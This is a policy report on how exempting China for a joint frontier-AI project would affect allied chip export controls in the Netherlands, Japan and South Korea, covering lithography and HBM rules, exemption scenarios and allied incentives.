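# How Chinese participation in a joint AI project would affect allied semiconductor controls

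## What would a joint AI project with China ask of allied chip controls?

A joint AI project is a programme in which several governments build frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) together. No such project with China exists. If governments set one up, it would run into export controls almost at once. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea sell chipmaking machines and memory that are subject to their own restrictions, American ones, or both. The United States could relax its controls so that China could take part (a project exemption), but this would not bind other governments. The question is whether the three allies would then keep their own controls on everything outside the project or let them weaken.

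Few firms make the goods needed to produce advanced AI chips, so the terms of a joint project would matter a great deal. If China got only computing power for one shared project, it would still need outsiders for the next generation of chips. If Chinese companies could also buy these goods freely from allied firms, they could in time make advanced AI chips in quantity at home, for any purpose, including a rival project.

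### From lithography machine to data centre

An AI chip starts as a design, usually from an American company such as Nvidia. A fabrication plant, or fab, then builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film of material, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it with light, an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film, and inspection machines look for faults. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times. TSMC, in Taiwan, owns the fabs that make Nvidia's best chips.

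Lithography machines are the hardest chipmaking equipment to replace. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells and which it has never shipped to China. Older immersion deep ultraviolet (immersion DUV) machines shine longer-wavelength light through a film of water. ASML and Japan's Nikon make these and may still sell some models to Chinese customers. A fab with only immersion DUV can approximate finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. Other Japanese firms, especially Tokyo Electron, compete with American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research to supply machines for coating, deposition and etching. If one country's firms stop selling such a machine, another country's firms can sometimes supply it instead, which is known as backfill.

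A processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough, or it sits idle. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it. A packaging plant mounts the stacks beside the processor on a shared base, and other firms install the finished chips in servers and the servers in data centres.

Mistakenly allowing the sale of a lithography machine is much harder to reverse than mistakenly allowing a sale of chips. A shipment of chips gives the buyer a fixed amount of computing power, whereas a lithography machine lets the buyer make chips for years, as long as the seller keeps servicing it and supplying spare parts.

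### Controls, licences and the long reach of American law

An export control is a law that forbids people to send certain goods, software or know-how to certain destinations, users or uses without a government licence. How freely officials grant licences matters as much as what the law covers. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs American export controls, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China and Macau (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Exporters still needed a licence, but the change opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one step behind the company's best.

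Most governments control only what leaves their own territory, but the United States also controls some goods made abroad. Under its foreign direct product rule, these goods can need an American licence if American technology, software or equipment was used to make them. Practically every advanced fab contains some American equipment, so the rule has a wide reach. The Bureau widened it in December 2024 with the *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. In November 2026 the Bureau kept the worldwide scope of the version that covers advanced computing, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A stack of South Korean memory can therefore need an American licence even if no American company handles it.

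This overlap makes it hard to tell which sales an exemption would allow. If the United States waives its own rule, a sale that only American law blocked can go ahead, but a sale that Dutch or Japanese law also blocks still needs permission from that country's government.

### Three sizes of project exemption

"Letting China in" could mean exemptions of quite different sizes, and allied governments would have a very different role in each. This report considers three, labeled A, B and C.

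In exemption A, Chinese staff use computers outside China, and no chips, memory stacks or machines cross the Chinese border. Until recently this would hardly have needed an exemption, because American controls applied to physical shipments. Chinese companies could rent American computing power in other countries, as Tang (2026) explained in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of that route. According to Morrison Foerster, suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there.

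The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. A frontier project would use far more. It could not avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites, because the rule adds up data centres that operate as one system. Moving into a building someone else had equipped would not help either, because a later change of use also triggers the licence requirement. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

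The test depends on where a customer or its parent company has its headquarters, and a body that several governments own jointly has no obvious parent. Lawyers might conclude that a project based in Geneva, for example, falls outside the rule, at least until a Chinese lab takes the results back to China. The rule would apply more clearly if a Chinese company owned the machines abroad, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that advanced chips for Chinese-headquartered firms need a licence outside China too.

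Exemption A would barely affect allied controls. The remote-access rule doesn't cover HBM sold separately, and no chipmaking tools would go to China. An ally that hosted the data centre would have to decide who may enter it and what know-how they may take away, but it could leave its controls on machines unchanged.

Exemption B would allow licensed AI chips to be sent to named project sites in China. Washington already licenses the H200, so the changes would be better chips, larger numbers, and conditions that tie them to a place and a purpose. The allied contribution is mostly parts built into the chips. SK Hynix sells memory for an Nvidia chip to customers outside China, and the American licence for the finished chip determines where it ends up. Exemption B would therefore require little of the three allies legally, but they would have to tolerate their toolmakers continuing to lose Chinese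 orders while an American company filled Chinese data centres with its best products.

Exemption C extends the relief to memory and chipmaking tools, so that a Chinese fab could make chips for the project. An American waiver does not license the export of a machine from the Netherlands or Japan, so the Dutch and Japanese governments would have to grant licences or change their rules. South Korean HBM is restricted mostly by American law, so an American waiver might be nearly enough by itself. Exemption C is also the one whose effects would outlast the project, because the machines would remain in China even if the members fell out after three years.

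### What would count as a fracture

A fracture in allied export controls is a visible loss of coordination. It would show if an ally repealed a control, licensed exports more freely, refused updates, or stopped enforcing. Complaints are poor evidence that coordination is failing, because allies complain about export controls all the time.

Repeal is the easiest change to see, since governments publish their laws. It is also the least likely to come first, because a minister who wants more sales can get them without the embarrassment of repeal. Freer licensing leaves the law untouched and may show up only months later, in trade figures or a company's accounts. Refusing to update the controls takes even longer to have an effect. A list of today's machines covers fewer of the important ones as toolmakers release new models and Chinese fabs find new uses for old ones. If enforcement stops, the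 law and the licences may still look sound even though nobody is checking where the goods went.

If the Dutch government licensed a machine for the project at Washington's request and on the agreed terms, the two governments would still be coordinating, however unwelcome the result. It would be a fracture if the Dutch government then began to approve similar machines for Chinese fabs that had nothing to do with the project. Even then, the project might not be the cause, since an ally that was already loosening its controls could be using the exemption as an excuse.

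### Where things stand in December 2026

No joint project with China is under negotiation. Researchers such as Haydn Belfield and William MacAskill have proposed international AI projects, but Washington and Beijing have agreed only to talk.

The talks grew out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026, where US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two sides announced a standing dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI. According to the American announcement, both leaders adopted the term, but the Chinese government's text kept to "AI". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two texts.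 Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, set a limit on the talks, writing in a post that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

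Both governments promised a further exchange in or by November, when Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen. Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the meeting, Washington announced the remote-access rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it, but *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the National Security Council and Bessent's own department, the Treasury. Bessent was therefore leading the talks on AI risk while his department helped to shut Chinese companies out of American computing abroad. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", in Xinhua's report of 17 November (2026),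 and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

The leaders met anyway, for about an hour. The main result on AI was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use it. The next day, Bessent described it as a rule against launching any major military operation "without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work in practice. The understanding goes further than the one Presidents Biden and Xi reached in Lima in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. EconoTimes'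 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi also called for coordination against AI's security risks, while Trump used the same gathering to oppose global regulation. The dispute over chips did not change, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised session. Five days after the leaders met, a commentary in Caixin, a Chinese news magazine, still described the next round as set for November (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). An earlier attempt gives some reason for caution. American and Chinese officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the technical experts on the American side and the political and foreign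 policy officials on the Chinese side. That channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Nothing the two governments have agreed to so far requires even exemption A. They can compare testing methods and call each other about accidents without an export licence.

### Should chip controls be up for trade?

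Deeper cooperation might need licences, and American specialists have been arguing since May about whether to offer them. Domino Theory, an online magazine, collected the main positions. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under President Biden, suspects that China sees Washington's wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions. He would pair a narrow safety dialogue with tighter controls that "expand the U.S. lead in AI as much as possible", then use that lead to press China to adopt American rules. Anthropic, an AI company that competes with Chinese labs, supports a similar policy. It argues that if Chinese models catch up, companies on both sides will rush their releases and both governments will be reluctant to regulate. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, again called for keeping the chip restrictions and cooperating with China on pacing AI development, according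 to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations regards the chip controls as "an act of aggression" that failed to stop China from building powerful AI, and thinks Washington should consider loosening them in return for a safety pact. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, makes the narrower point that a strategy that treats Chinese progress as illegitimate "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier".

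This dispute is partly about fact. Mallaby is right that China built strong models despite the controls, but McGuire and Anthropic care about the size of the gap, which might have been smaller without them. The autumn of 2026 offers a small test of Triolo's point. China agreed to the dialogue in September with the main controls in force, and Xi went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting three days after Washington added another. The controls have evidently not stopped the two governments from talking. But the talks have produced little technical work, which is roughly what Triolo would predict, and a joint project would require far more trust than a hotline. Some Chinese specialists doubt that anything so ambitious is possible, whatever the concessions. One, quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina, calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers narrow work, such as exchanges on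 safety evaluation and joint exercises.

Both sides of this argument say little about the allies and treat chip controls as something the United States can keep or trade. That is close to true for computing abroad and finished American chips, but not for chipmaking tools, because the United States would be offering China machines that only the Dutch and Japanese governments can license.

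## What do the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control, and under whose law?

The Dutch and Japanese governments restrict chipmaking tools under their own laws. They wrote these rules after an agreement with Washington, but the rules would stay in force if Washington dropped its controls. South Korea's high-bandwidth memory, by contrast, stays out of China mainly because of an American rule.

Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, distinguish four kinds of export control, which restrict listed goods, sales to particular users, sales for particular uses, and services such as maintenance. The United States uses all four against China's chip industry. The Dutch and Japanese rules on chipmaking tools are essentially lists of goods, and officials decide who may receive those goods when a company applies for a licence.

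### The understanding of January 2023

Washington consulted its allies before imposing the October 2022 controls, but it acted alone. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this "a major diplomatic gamble". American toolmakers had to give up Chinese orders that Dutch and Japanese firms could still fill. Washington initially applied the foreign direct product rule to chips made abroad but not to the machines that make them, as Swanson (2023) explained in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology*, so it had to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict the machines themselves.

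The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an agreement on 27 January 2023, after talks in Washington. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the agreement would extend some of the American controls to ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron, and that the governments planned no public announcement. One of Swanson's sources said that the agreement included at least some limits on deep ultraviolet lithography. Emily Benson, a trade specialist at CSIS, expected the three countries to need months or years to align their rules.

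The governments have never published the text. In March 2023 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that technological developments and talks with "international partners" had shown the need for new controls, but she didn't name the partners (Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023) reproduces the letter). A Volt member of parliament later asked Schreinemacher's successor, Reinette Klever, whether the Americans had promised anything in return. Klever declined to answer, citing confidentiality (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (2024)).

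The secrecy matters for a joint project because outsiders cannot tell whether the United States must consult its partners before relaxing a control, or whether the partners may relax theirs if it does. Outsiders can read only the national rules that followed.

### The Netherlands

The Dutch restriction on EUV machines predates the understanding. The Dutch government has blocked their sale to China since 2019, when the first Trump administration pressed it to do so, according to DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026). EUV machines already required an export licence, so the government stopped granting one for China and needed no new law. The strictest allied control is therefore a licensing decision, which a Dutch minister could reverse without amending any law or regulation.

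Immersion DUV machines did need a new rule. Minister Schreinemacher would have preferred to list them through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that agrees control lists by consensus, but Russia is a member and could block the proposal. She instead used a power under EU law that lets a member state add goods to its own list for reasons of public security or human rights. The *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), published in the Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette, has required an export licence since 1 September 2023 for the more advanced immersion machines and some other tools, including equipment for depositing very thin metal films.

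The order picks out lithography machines by two measurements. One is the smallest feature that a machine can print in a single exposure, which the order calculates in a standard way:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. A typical immersion machine uses 193-nanometre light and has an aperture of 1.35, which gives a minimum feature size of about 36 nanometres. The best dry machines, which work without water, reach an aperture of about 0.93, which gives about 52 nanometres. The order applies at 45 nanometres or below, so it covers immersion machines but not dry ones.

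The other measurement is overlay, which is how accurately a machine places a new pattern on top of one already printed. Overlay matters most for the repeated exposures that a fab without EUV machines relies on. The 2023 order covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, which in ASML's range means the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later models.

A year later, Klever extended the requirement to machines with an overlay of up to 2.40 nanometres (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp*, 2024). This brought in two older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i. Klever said that technological advances had increased the security risks of exporting them, but that officials would judge each application separately, "so this is not an export ban" (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor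 manufacturing equipment*, 2024). The ministry expected nine extra applications at the start, then five a year. With so few decisions, a handful of approvals could change what Chinese fabs can do.

ASML (2024) called the extension "a technical change", because it had previously needed an American licence to ship the two models and would now apply to the Dutch government instead. The American regulation that ASML cited does not apply if the exporting country has the machine on its own control list. So if the Dutch government took the NXT:1980i off its list, the American requirement would return for sales to advanced Chinese fabs, unless the United States had dropped it by then.

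From April 2025 the Dutch list also covered some measuring and inspection equipment, according to Government of the Netherlands' *Export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment to be tightened* (2025). The most important change since then received less attention. In November 2025 the European Union added a number of goods to its common control list, including some on which the international regimes had failed to reach unanimity (University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* summarises the update). The NXT:2000i and its successors moved from the Dutch list to the European one. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) shows what stayed under purely Dutch law:

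- the older immersion machines
- equipment that raises the output of a controlled lithography machine by 1% or more
- systems that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on large wafers
- various deposition and cleaning tools
- software that optimises the masks for DUV lithography

A Dutch minister can still lift the controls on the older machines by signing an order, but lifting those on the newer machines would now require a change to the European list. That list obliges every member state to require a licence for the newer machines, whereas the Dutch order applied only to exports from the Netherlands. The Dutch government still decides on ASML's applications, so the European listing has not made it any harder to license more freely.

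#### Spare parts and servicing

A government that controls spare parts and software updates has some influence over ASML machines already in China. The Dutch rules do not control services separately, but Klever told parliament in October 2024 that they cover servicing indirectly, because an exporter needs a licence for the specially designed parts, software and technology used in it. The 2024 extension applied the licence requirement to the older machines as well. An engineer who flew to China and adjusted a machine with ordinary tools might need no Dutch licence, though few serious repairs would be that simple.

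American law fills part of the gap. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* mentions limits on what "US persons" may do to support equipment for advanced Chinese fabs, even if the equipment is not American. It also mentions licences for supplying American-made items to particular Chinese companies. Some members of Congress want the allies to go further. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would press them to match American limits on servicing and on more DUV models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act*).

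#### How Dutch officials decide

The letter of March 2023 sets out three aims for judging applications: to keep Dutch goods from contributing to undesirable uses, such as weapons; to avoid undesirable long-term dependence on others; and to keep the country's technological lead. Officials weigh the product, its possible uses, the buyer and the destination. Klever later said that security interests are decisive, although the government also considers a level playing field for companies.

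These aims do not mention American policy, so a minister could conclude that a machine for a jointly run project serves them, or that it does not, whatever Washington has decided. The government may also go back on an approval, as it did in late 2023 when it partly revoked a licence to export two DUV models to China, according to DutchNews.

### Japan

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issued its rules in May 2023 and brought them into force on 23 July. They cover 23 types of equipment, for which Japanese suppliers need a licence under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*. Eleven are deposition tools, and the others are for lithography, etching, cleaning, heat treatment and inspection. The list is much broader than the first Dutch one, as expected given that Japanese firms make equipment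 for nearly every step of chipmaking.

Japan's rules do not mention China. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* notes that they apply to every destination, although much of the press took China to be the target. But exporters can use a simpler application for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. China is not one of them, so a company needs individual permission for each sale of a listed tool there, as Tom's Hardware's *Japan Officially Restricts Sales of Chipmaking Equipment to China* explains.

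This design is diplomatically useful because Japanese ministers can say that they discriminate against nobody. It also makes Japanese policy hard to observe, because METI could approve many more Chinese applications without changing the published rules. A joint project would give it a respectable reason to do so. The Dutch rules, which Klever described to parliament as "country-neutral", have the same property.

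METI has kept adding to the list. In January 2025 it published a draft, translated in CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, with tighter limits on testing and measuring equipment, design software, materials and some chips. The new controls took effect on 28 May. Bloomberg Law's *China Vows to Respond to Japan's Chips Export Controls* (2025) lists photomasks (the plates that carry a chip's pattern) and annealing machines among the additions, and reports that China objected to more than ten items. Asia Business Daily's *After the US, Japan and the Netherlands Set Advanced Technology Export Barriers* gives a higher count of 22 types of chipmaking equipment, probably because it includes items already on the list that became subject to stricter terms.

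The same update extended controls to AI chips that can exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and to computers that contain them. Nvidia lists the H200 at 900 gigabytes a second, so exporting it from Japan now requires a Japanese licence. According to METI, a further revision took effect on 14 February 2026, following agreements in the international control regimes. Japan can make such changes by ministerial order, so METI can keep up with new products, but a later government could remove items just as quickly.

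### South Korea

In practice, South Korea controls the know-how for making advanced memory more tightly than the memory itself. Under the first of its two main relevant laws, the Foreign Trade Act, exporters need permission for "strategic items", and the list of these largely follows what the international regimes have agreed. The second, a law on industrial technology, requires companies to notify the government or get its approval before they transfer "national core technology" abroad. This includes know-how for designing and making advanced DRAM, the memory chips that go into an HBM stack.

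The United States restricted sales of HBM to China through a Bureau of Industry and Security rule in December 2024, and South Korea did not adopt a matching control at the time. The rule uses a measure called memory bandwidth density, which is the amount of data a stack can move per second divided by its area. The threshold is 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack built to the HBM3 standard moves about 819 gigabytes per second and occupies roughly 110 square millimetres, so its density is more than 7. The Bureau said that every HBM stack in production at the time was above the threshold.

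The foreign direct product rule extends this control to HBM stacks made in South Korea. Licence applications for China face a presumption of denial, with a narrow exception for some older stacks sent to packaging plants under strict conditions. Once a manufacturer mounts the memory beside a processor, the package counts as a processor, and the licence for the finished chip covers the memory inside. An H200 can therefore legally enter China with South Korean HBM inside, although SK Hynix cannot sell the same stacks to a Chinese chip designer.

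#### Who is exempt from the American rule

The December 2024 rule also extended American law to more chipmaking tools made abroad. It exempted exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea. Washington was in effect trusting the Dutch and Japanese governments to run their own controls. South Korean toolmakers, which are much smaller than ASML or Tokyo Electron, sometimes need American permission to sell advanced equipment to China. The exemption does not cover the HBM control, so a South Korean company could not avoid that control by moving production to one of the 33 countries.

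#### South Korean factories in China

Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. These factories depend on American tools and parts, which the October 2022 controls would have cut off. The Bureau first gave the two companies a one-year waiver. In October 2023 it made them "validated end users", a standing authorisation that let them bring in approved equipment without applying for a licence for each shipment.

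In August 2025 the Bureau announced that it would end the authorisation on 31 December. It said it intended to grant licences to keep the existing factories running, but not to expand their capacity or upgrade their technology. Shortly before the deadline it approved shipments to both companies for 2026. The companies now have to request a year's supply of equipment at a time, and the US government can reconsider every year. Dutch and Japanese tools for the same factories need a licence from the exporting country's government if they are on its control list, since neither list makes an exception for a South Korean owner.

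South Korea therefore has few controls of its own to loosen on these goods. If the United States lifted the HBM rule, South Korea would have to write a new control to keep the memory out of China. The annual approvals let the United States pressure the two companies, but the South Korean government would still need a reason to restrict its most successful exporters once the United States stopped asking it to.

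### What China can still buy

The table shows the position in late 2026. "Named buyers" are the Chinese companies for which the United States requires special licences.

| Goods | Main sellers | Allied control | American control | What China can still buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Licence needed; the Dutch government has refused since 2019 | Licence needed | Nothing |
| Newer immersion DUV (NXT:2000i and later) | ASML | EU list; Dutch licence | Limits on American parts, American staff and named buyers | Only machines that the Dutch government licenses |
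| Older immersion DUV (NXT:1970i and 1980i) | ASML | Dutch list; Dutch licence | The same limits; a further requirement would return if the Dutch control ended | Machines that the Dutch government licenses |
| Dry DUV machines | ASML, Nikon | Generally none | Limits on named buyers | Most models |
| Immersion DUV, deposition, etching and other listed tools from Japan | Nikon, Tokyo Electron | Individual METI licence | Exempt from the 2024 extension; limits on American parts, American staff and named buyers | Unlisted tools, and listed ones that METI licenses |
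| HBM stacks | SK Hynix, Samsung | No control to match the American one | Licence needed; presumption of denial | Almost no separate stacks; HBM inside chips that Washington licenses |
| Tools for South Korean factories in China | American, Dutch and Japanese firms | Licence from the exporting country for listed tools | Annual approval | Enough to keep existing lines running |

### What each exemption would release

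Exemption A, in which Chinese staff use computers outside China, would mainly require Washington to waive its own rule on remote access. Dutch and Japanese law could still apply if the work moved from training models to making chips, because both governments control technology as well as machines. Keeping the project's Chinese staff away from semiconductor manufacturing would avoid this.

Exemption B, which sends finished AI chips to project sites in China, would work almost as simply. An American licence for the chip also covers the South Korean memory inside it. Under Japanese rules in force since May 2025, a supplier that assembled servers in Japan or shipped them from there would also need METI's approval if the chips were fast enough. The supplier could avoid this requirement by assembling and shipping the servers elsewhere, so Japan could block exports from its own territory but could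 not stop the project.

Exemption C, which adds memory and chipmaking tools, would affect the three allies differently. South Korean HBM could go to China as soon as Washington waived its rule, unless Seoul blocked it. South Korean toolmakers could also sell any tools that only American law had blocked. ASML and Tokyo Electron would still need licences from their own governments for every listed machine. The Dutch licence requirement would also cover the parts and software that keep the machines working, so the Dutch government would face the decision again for years after delivery.

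The Dutch government could license one machine for one project site without changing its policy towards any other Chinese fab. Its 2023 order requires an applicant to name the final destination and the end user, and allows the minister to attach conditions to a licence. The minister can withdraw the licence if the exporter breaks those conditions or if foreign and security policy requires it.

Much would also depend on how Washington worded its own waiver. If the waiver covered only the project, the Dutch government would gain little for ASML at China's advanced fabs by dropping its own control, because the American requirement for the NXT:1970i and 1980i would then apply to all other sales. If Washington repealed the requirement altogether, the Dutch list would be the main legal barrier to selling those machines to those fabs.

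## How would a US exemption change the allies' reasons to keep controls?

After a US exemption, whether the three allies keep restricting sales to China would depend largely on what they lose and gain from the controls. An exemption would change both, and some of the changes would strengthen the case for keeping the controls.

### Why governments keep controls that cost them money

A country that imposes an export control loses sales, but every country that fears the buyer benefits. Each government therefore has an incentive to let others impose the controls, especially if a foreign competitor would fill the order anyway.

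In *Economic Containment* (1992), Michael Mastanduno examined CoCom, the group through which the United States and its allies restricted trade with the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. West European governments went along with an embargo on goods of clear military value, but resisted American attempts to damage the Soviet economy more broadly. Mastanduno also argued that the embargo depended on American leadership, which included holding American firms to the rules. Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) analysed 99 cases of economic sanctions and found that other countries joined more readily if the leading country accepted large costs itself. Martin attributed this to credibility, since a government that gives up its own trade probably means what it says.

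*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2023), by the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, has since modeled the leading country's threats formally. In the model, a powerful country can demand more of foreign firms and governments by threatening to cut off several things at once, such as finance and technology, than by making each threat separately. But the target complies only as long as complying would hurt it less than the threatened loss.

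### A condition for keeping a control

These ideas fit into a simple condition. An ally keeps a control while

S + W > L + R

- **S is the security benefit**, the harm that the ally's own control prevents. It equals e × T. T is the harm the government expects if China can buy the goods freely, and e is the fraction of that harm the control prevents, given what other countries do.
- **W is expected American rewards and penalties.** It adds what Washington would give the ally for keeping the control to what Washington would take away for dropping it, each multiplied by the probability that Washington would act.
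- **L is lost sales**, the profit that the ally's firms would make in China without the control, minus what they earn by selling the same goods elsewhere.
- **R is expected Chinese retaliation**, the damage that China would do because of the control, multiplied by its probability. Retaliation that would happen anyway doesn't count.

All four terms are annual amounts of money, as the government judges them. No ministry is likely to do this calculation, and ministries within one government may disagree about every term. The condition is still useful because an exemption can have an effect only by changing at least one of the terms.

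### What China buys from the four companies

ASML, Tokyo Electron, Samsung and SK Hynix would bear much of the cost. China's share of their revenue has fallen but is still at least a fifth at each company.

| Company | China's share of revenue, earlier | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Nearly a third (2025) | About 20% (expected for 2026) |
| Tokyo Electron | 50% (April–June 2024) | 27% (January–March 2026) |
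| Samsung | About 31% (first half of 2024) | About 29% (first half of 2025) |
| SK Hynix | 30% (first half of 2024) | 24.8% (April–June 2026) |

China's share of ASML's sales fell mainly because other customers bought more. In July, ASML (2026) expected China to provide about 20% of the year's sales. In an October interview, transcribed in *ASML Holding NV* (2026), ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, put the year's total sales at €44–45 billion, 36% more than in 2025. Sales to China would therefore be about €9 billion, compared with a little over €10 billion in 2025, when China made up nearly a third of revenue, as Stanciuc notes. Takshashila Institution's *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026) infers that ASML expects to keep selling older DUV machines to China.

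Japanese toolmakers have lost business in China. Five of them, including Tokyo Electron, sold ¥1.47 trillion ($9.2 billion) of equipment there in their last fiscal year, 12% less than the year before. It was their first such decline, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarised by the Chinese state-run Global Times. The report also gives the figures for Tokyo Electron in the table. TrendForce (2026) notes that Chinese sales fell further, by nearly 20%, at the three main Japanese suppliers of tools that form circuits on the wafer. Nikkei Asia attributes the overall decline to Beijing's promotion of Chinese suppliers, so Japan would probably have lost some of these sales even without controls.

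The figures for Samsung are the oldest and include phones and televisions. The 2024 figures come from the South China Morning Post and the 2025 figures from SemiMedia, which lists 28.8 trillion won for China, about 29% of the total for the four overseas regions listed. At SK Hynix, China's share fell to 19.7% in 2025 and then recovered, according to the company's share prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026). Total revenue more than tripled in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Revenue from China in that quarter was almost $13 billion, according to SEC-API.io's *SK hynix* (2026).

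These figures measure what the companies still sell to China, whereas L depends on the sales they have to refuse. In 2026 a refused sale costs them little, because they cannot meet demand from their other customers. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that raising capacity by 30% in 2027 and another 30% in 2028 would not satisfy demand. If ASML cannot sell a machine to a Chinese fab, it can usually sell it to another customer or use the factory space to build a different model. SK Hynix reports that demand for its memory exceeds supply, and Samsung (2026) expects its supply constraints to continue. Tokyo Electron's finance chief, Hiroshi Kawamoto, expected sales of tools for advanced chips to make up for the decline in sales to China, according to TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025).

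This could change quickly. In the second quarter of 2025, Samsung's operating profit fell 55%, partly because of American curbs on sales of AI chips to China, according to The Star's *Samsung Q2 profit drops 55% on weak AI chip sales, China curbs* (2025). A year later it was more than 19 times higher (Fortune, 2026), although the American ban on selling HBM stacks to China was still in force. The control mattered much less because the rest of the market was booming. If the boom ends, L will rise at all four companies. By mid-October 2026, the main American index of chip shares had already fallen more than 11% below its high of 6 October, according to Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026).

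### How China retaliates

China can hurt an ally by restricting supplies or market access, or by using regulation against it. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths would need a Chinese licence. TrendForce reports that ASML uses Chinese rare earths in critical components.

The Nexperia dispute began at about the same time. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple chips that go into almost every car. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at the company, saying it feared the loss of important know-how. Four days later China stopped Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting. Those plants package most of the chips the company makes in Europe, and carmakers soon ran short. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

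China also put pressure on Japan after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested in November 2025 that an attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. In January 2026, China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users and opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that chipmakers use to deposit thin films.

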